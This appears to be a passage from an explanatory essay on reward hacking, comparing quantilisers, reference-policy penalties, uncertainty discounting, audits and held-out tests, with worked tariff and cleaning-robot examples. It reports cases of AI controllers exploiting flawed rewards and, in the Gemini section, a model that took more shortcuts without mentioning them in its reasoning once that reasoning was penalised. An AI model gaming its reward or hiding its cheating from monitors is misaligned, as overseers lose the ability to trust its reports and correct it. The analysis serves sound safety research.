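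Overload is itself only a proxy for transformer damage, since a cool transformer can tolerate short overloads. The simulation did not model temperature or ageing. California's emissions signal for subsidised batteries has a similar weakness because it relies on an estimate of marginal emissions.

### Choosing at random among good actions

A designer who doesn't know what the objective omits can't put a price on it, but can pursue the objective less hard. Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this in 2016, called a *quantiliser*. It takes a collection of ordinary actions, such as schedules that human operators have used, ranks them by the measured objective, and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

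This can make any particular action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original collection. If hidden costs can't be negative, then

expected hidden cost ≤ (expected hidden cost of an ordinary action) / q

Suppose a company has 1,000 past schedules whose measured savings are spread evenly up to €100. The schedule with the highest measured saving also causes €1,000 of damage that doesn't appear on the bill, and the others cause none.

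| Chosen from | Average measured saving | Expected damage | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All schedules | €50 | €1 | €49 |
| Best 10% | €95 | €10 | €85 |
| Best 1% | €100 | €100 | €0 |
| The single best | €100 | €1,000 | −€900 |

Choosing from the best tenth of schedules keeps most of the saving and avoids most of the damage. The company doesn't need to know which schedule is harmful, but it needs some idea of how bad ordinary schedules can be to choose the fraction q. However, a quantiliser never reliably picks the best schedule, even when that schedule is harmless, and it can't invent one outside the collection.

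It also gives little protection against a harmful action that is already common. If the warehouse manager used to run the diesel generator on one day in ten, and those days had the lowest electricity bills, the best tenth would all be generator days. Small risks also add up, so a controller that takes one every five minutes may be likely to cause damage within a month.

### Staying close to an ordinary policy

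*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, lists quantilisers as an alternative but tests a different way to stay near ordinary behaviour. Its method trains a controller on the measured reward minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy, such as a model of how people usually drive.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a measured reward a *correlated proxy* if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. By this definition, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes unless cars block a ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the measured reward earns less true reward than the reference policy.

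The penalty depends on how often the new policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, compared with the reference policy. If D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence between these frequencies, and gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy, the paper proves that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (measured gain − D√(1 − r²))

Suppose ordinary drivers spend 1 percent of their time stopped on a ramp. Raising this to 2 percent gives D = 0.1, but raising it to 50 percent gives D = 4.9, so the penalty falls mostly on large changes in rare behaviour. If r is 0.8, a policy with a measured gain of 0.9 and D = 1 has a true gain of at least 0.375. For a policy with a higher measured gain of 1.0 but D = 2, the lower bound is −0.25, so a true gain is not guaranteed.

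The factor √(1 − r²) is the sine of the angle whose cosine is r. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule uses a threshold of the same form. Both rules require the designer to know, at least roughly, how well the two rewards agree.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, epidemic and diabetes simulations from Pan and colleagues, and on a language model with a larger reward model as the true score. They reversed the roles in the diabetes case, so that health is the true objective and the measured reward gives priority to the cost of insulin. Higher scores are better:

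| True reward | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 |
| Trained with no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 16.9 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.7 | −43.4 | not run |

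Every policy trained without a penalty did far worse than the reference policy. With the chi-squared penalty, the controller achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement over the reference policy in the traffic and diabetes simulations, but only 11 percent in the epidemic simulation, where the best policies were probably too far from the reference.

The usual penalty in language-model training compares only the probabilities of individual actions. It did not improve on the reference policy in the diabetes simulation, because slightly smaller insulin doses every five minutes add up to very different blood sugar levels. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, so the last column shows little difference between them.

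For each method, these scores use the tested penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to set the strength from an estimate of r, and might do worse. The method also needs a reference policy that is already acceptable. If human operators routinely exploit a tariff, staying close to their behaviour preserves the exploit. The researchers did not train the language model on its supposedly true score, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that score too.

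### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach is to trust the measured reward less where it seems unreliable. In Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, an agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value and also receives reward ratings from three simulated human annotators. With the paper's main settings, it scores each action as

score = average value / (1 + disagreement among estimates + disagreement among annotators)

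If an action has an average value of 4 and the annotators disagree by 1, its score is 2, so the agent prefers an action that everyone agrees is worth 3. But if the annotators are all confident and wrong about the first action, its score stays at 4 and the agent takes it.

Singha tested the method on grids with trap cells that give a reward although the true objective penalises them. On the largest grid, agents with the discount visited traps 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times for a standard learning algorithm, a reduction of 93.6 percent. Training them took two to three times as much computation.

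The experiment doesn't really test the confident-and-wrong case, because Singha programmed one annotator to give much more variable ratings in trap cells than elsewhere, so the disagreement marked where the traps were. When Singha removed the annotators' disagreement from the formula, trap visits on the smallest grid rose from about zero to 4, compared with 16 for an ordinary agent. Disagreement among the value estimates therefore helped, but this disagreement tended to fall as the agent became familiar with a trap. A proper test would use annotators who all overrate the trap by the same amount.

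The reported numbers also conflict. Another table gives 10 trap visits instead of 274 for the same method on the same grid. On the smallest grid, the agent's true return was −4.0, exactly what it would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the trap or the goal, yet its observed return of 9.1 suggests it reached the goal. The direction of the main result is plausible, but the size of the reduction is weak evidence because an agent can also avoid traps by wandering without reaching the goal.

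A tariff is a particularly hard case for this method. The battery controller at Solaize could correctly predict with certainty that drawing power below the recorded peak wouldn't raise the demand charge. Its estimates of the bill don't reflect any cost that the bill omits, so there is no uncertainty to discount.

### Revising the measure and checking it

Changing the measure can remove a gap without changing the optimiser. For example, resetting the demand peak every day shortens the period in which power below it is free. But optimisers adapt to the new measure. Under the European Union's new fuel test, the gap between official and actual consumption began to grow again within a few years. Frequent updates to an electricity tariff also make it harder for customers to plan investments.

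An audit leaves the everyday measure in place and occasionally checks it against something more expensive. Whether this deters anyone depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. If p is the chance of being caught, the Rumford paper mill's expected profit in millions of dollars was the payments it could expect to keep, minus the expected penalty and the cost of inflating its baseline:

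2.84 × (1 − p) − 10 × p − 0.12

This is negative only if p is above about 21 percent. A smaller penalty would require more frequent audits. The calculation also assumes that the mill takes the penalty into account. A learned controller does so only if its training includes audits and their consequences.

A held-out measure can cost less than an audit, but it can become less reliable if designers use it repeatedly. Suppose a bad controller has a 5 percent chance of passing a held-out test by luck. If a company independently trains 20 bad controllers and tests each one, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. If the company then chooses a controller because it passed, it has used the test for selection, even though the score played no part in training. A fresh test of the chosen controller would expose most of these lucky passes.

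### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers check the reasoning that language models write out for signs of cheating, but this check fails more seriously if its result becomes part of the reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning too. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

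The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The 61 percent refers to how often words related to cheating appeared. Over the same training run, features of the answers that suggest cheating became 26 percent more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same percentage, then for every 100 at the start:

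| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts with some mention in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts with no mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Cheating probably increased, since the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A developer who counted only the suspicious words would conclude that cheating had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence about what caused the 26 percent increase, since training on a flawed reward can increase cheating whether or not anyone penalises the reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the figures may not carry over to larger runs.

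Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The drawback is that developers who see a model plan to cheat can't just penalise the plan. They have to fix the task or reward that made cheating worthwhile, and keep the reasoning as evidence.

### A worked check of a tariff

A designer can look for gaps before choosing a remedy. Suppose a depot must charge its electric vans with 240 kWh every night between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Electricity costs €0.15 per kWh until 2 a.m. and €0.20 after that. The depot also pays a monthly demand charge of €10 per kW. Its highest draw so far this month is 100 kW, and its lights and other equipment use 20 kW at night.

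The bill leaves out the strain on the transformer that the depot shares with its neighbours, wear on the van batteries and emissions from power plants. The check below covers only the transformer, which can safely carry 150 kW. The neighbours use 90 kW until 2 a.m. and much less afterwards.

One way to start closing the gap is to find where the marginal price is zero. The demand charge doesn't rise until the depot exceeds 100 kW, so the vans can draw up to 80 kW without adding to it. Before 2 a.m., however, the transformer reaches its limit when the vans draw only 40 kW, so drawing between 40 and 80 kW strains it without increasing the demand charge.

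Charging evenly all night uses 30 kW and puts half the energy in the cheap hours. Moving the other 120 kWh to those hours saves €0.05 per kWh, or €6 a night. That is enough for an optimiser to shift the charging, but too little to justify a new peak, since each extra kilowatt above 100 would cost €10.

We can compare the policies on a held-out measure. Suppose a meter on the transformer records the energy above 150 kW, and engineers estimate that each of those kilowatt-hours causes €0.10 of wear.

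| Policy | Electricity for the vans | Energy above the transformer's limit | Wear | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge evenly at 30 kW | €42 | 0 kWh | €0 | €42 |
| Minimise the bill: 60 kW until 2 a.m. | €36 | 80 kWh | €8 | €44 |
| 40 kW until 2 a.m., 20 kW afterwards | €40 | 0 kWh | €0 | €40 |

The policy that minimises the bill lowers it by €6 compared with even charging but raises the true cost by €2. The third policy is better than both, and the supplier could bring it about by charging more than €0.05 for each kilowatt-hour above the transformer's limit, which would cancel the gain from using the cheap hours. Neth's ideal loss, the most that a meter and a new tariff would be worth, is €4 a night.

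The conclusion depends on the estimate of wear. If wear cost €0.03 per kWh, the policy that minimises the bill would have a true cost of €38.40 and would be the best of the three. The supplier should therefore repeat the comparison with low and high estimates of wear before changing the tariff.

The same check works for a reward function. Before training any robot, Osei wrote one policy that covered all the dirt it reached and another that always delivered the dirt to the bin, and ran both on 20 random layouts. Their average sensor scores were almost the same, 24.0 and 23.9, but the first policy delivered 0 units and the second delivered 3.6. This showed that the sensor couldn't distinguish cleaning up dirt from hiding it. This check can reveal only the exploits that someone thinks to write down, so it also helps to train a controller on the flawed reward in simulation and see where its score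 diverges from the held-out measure.
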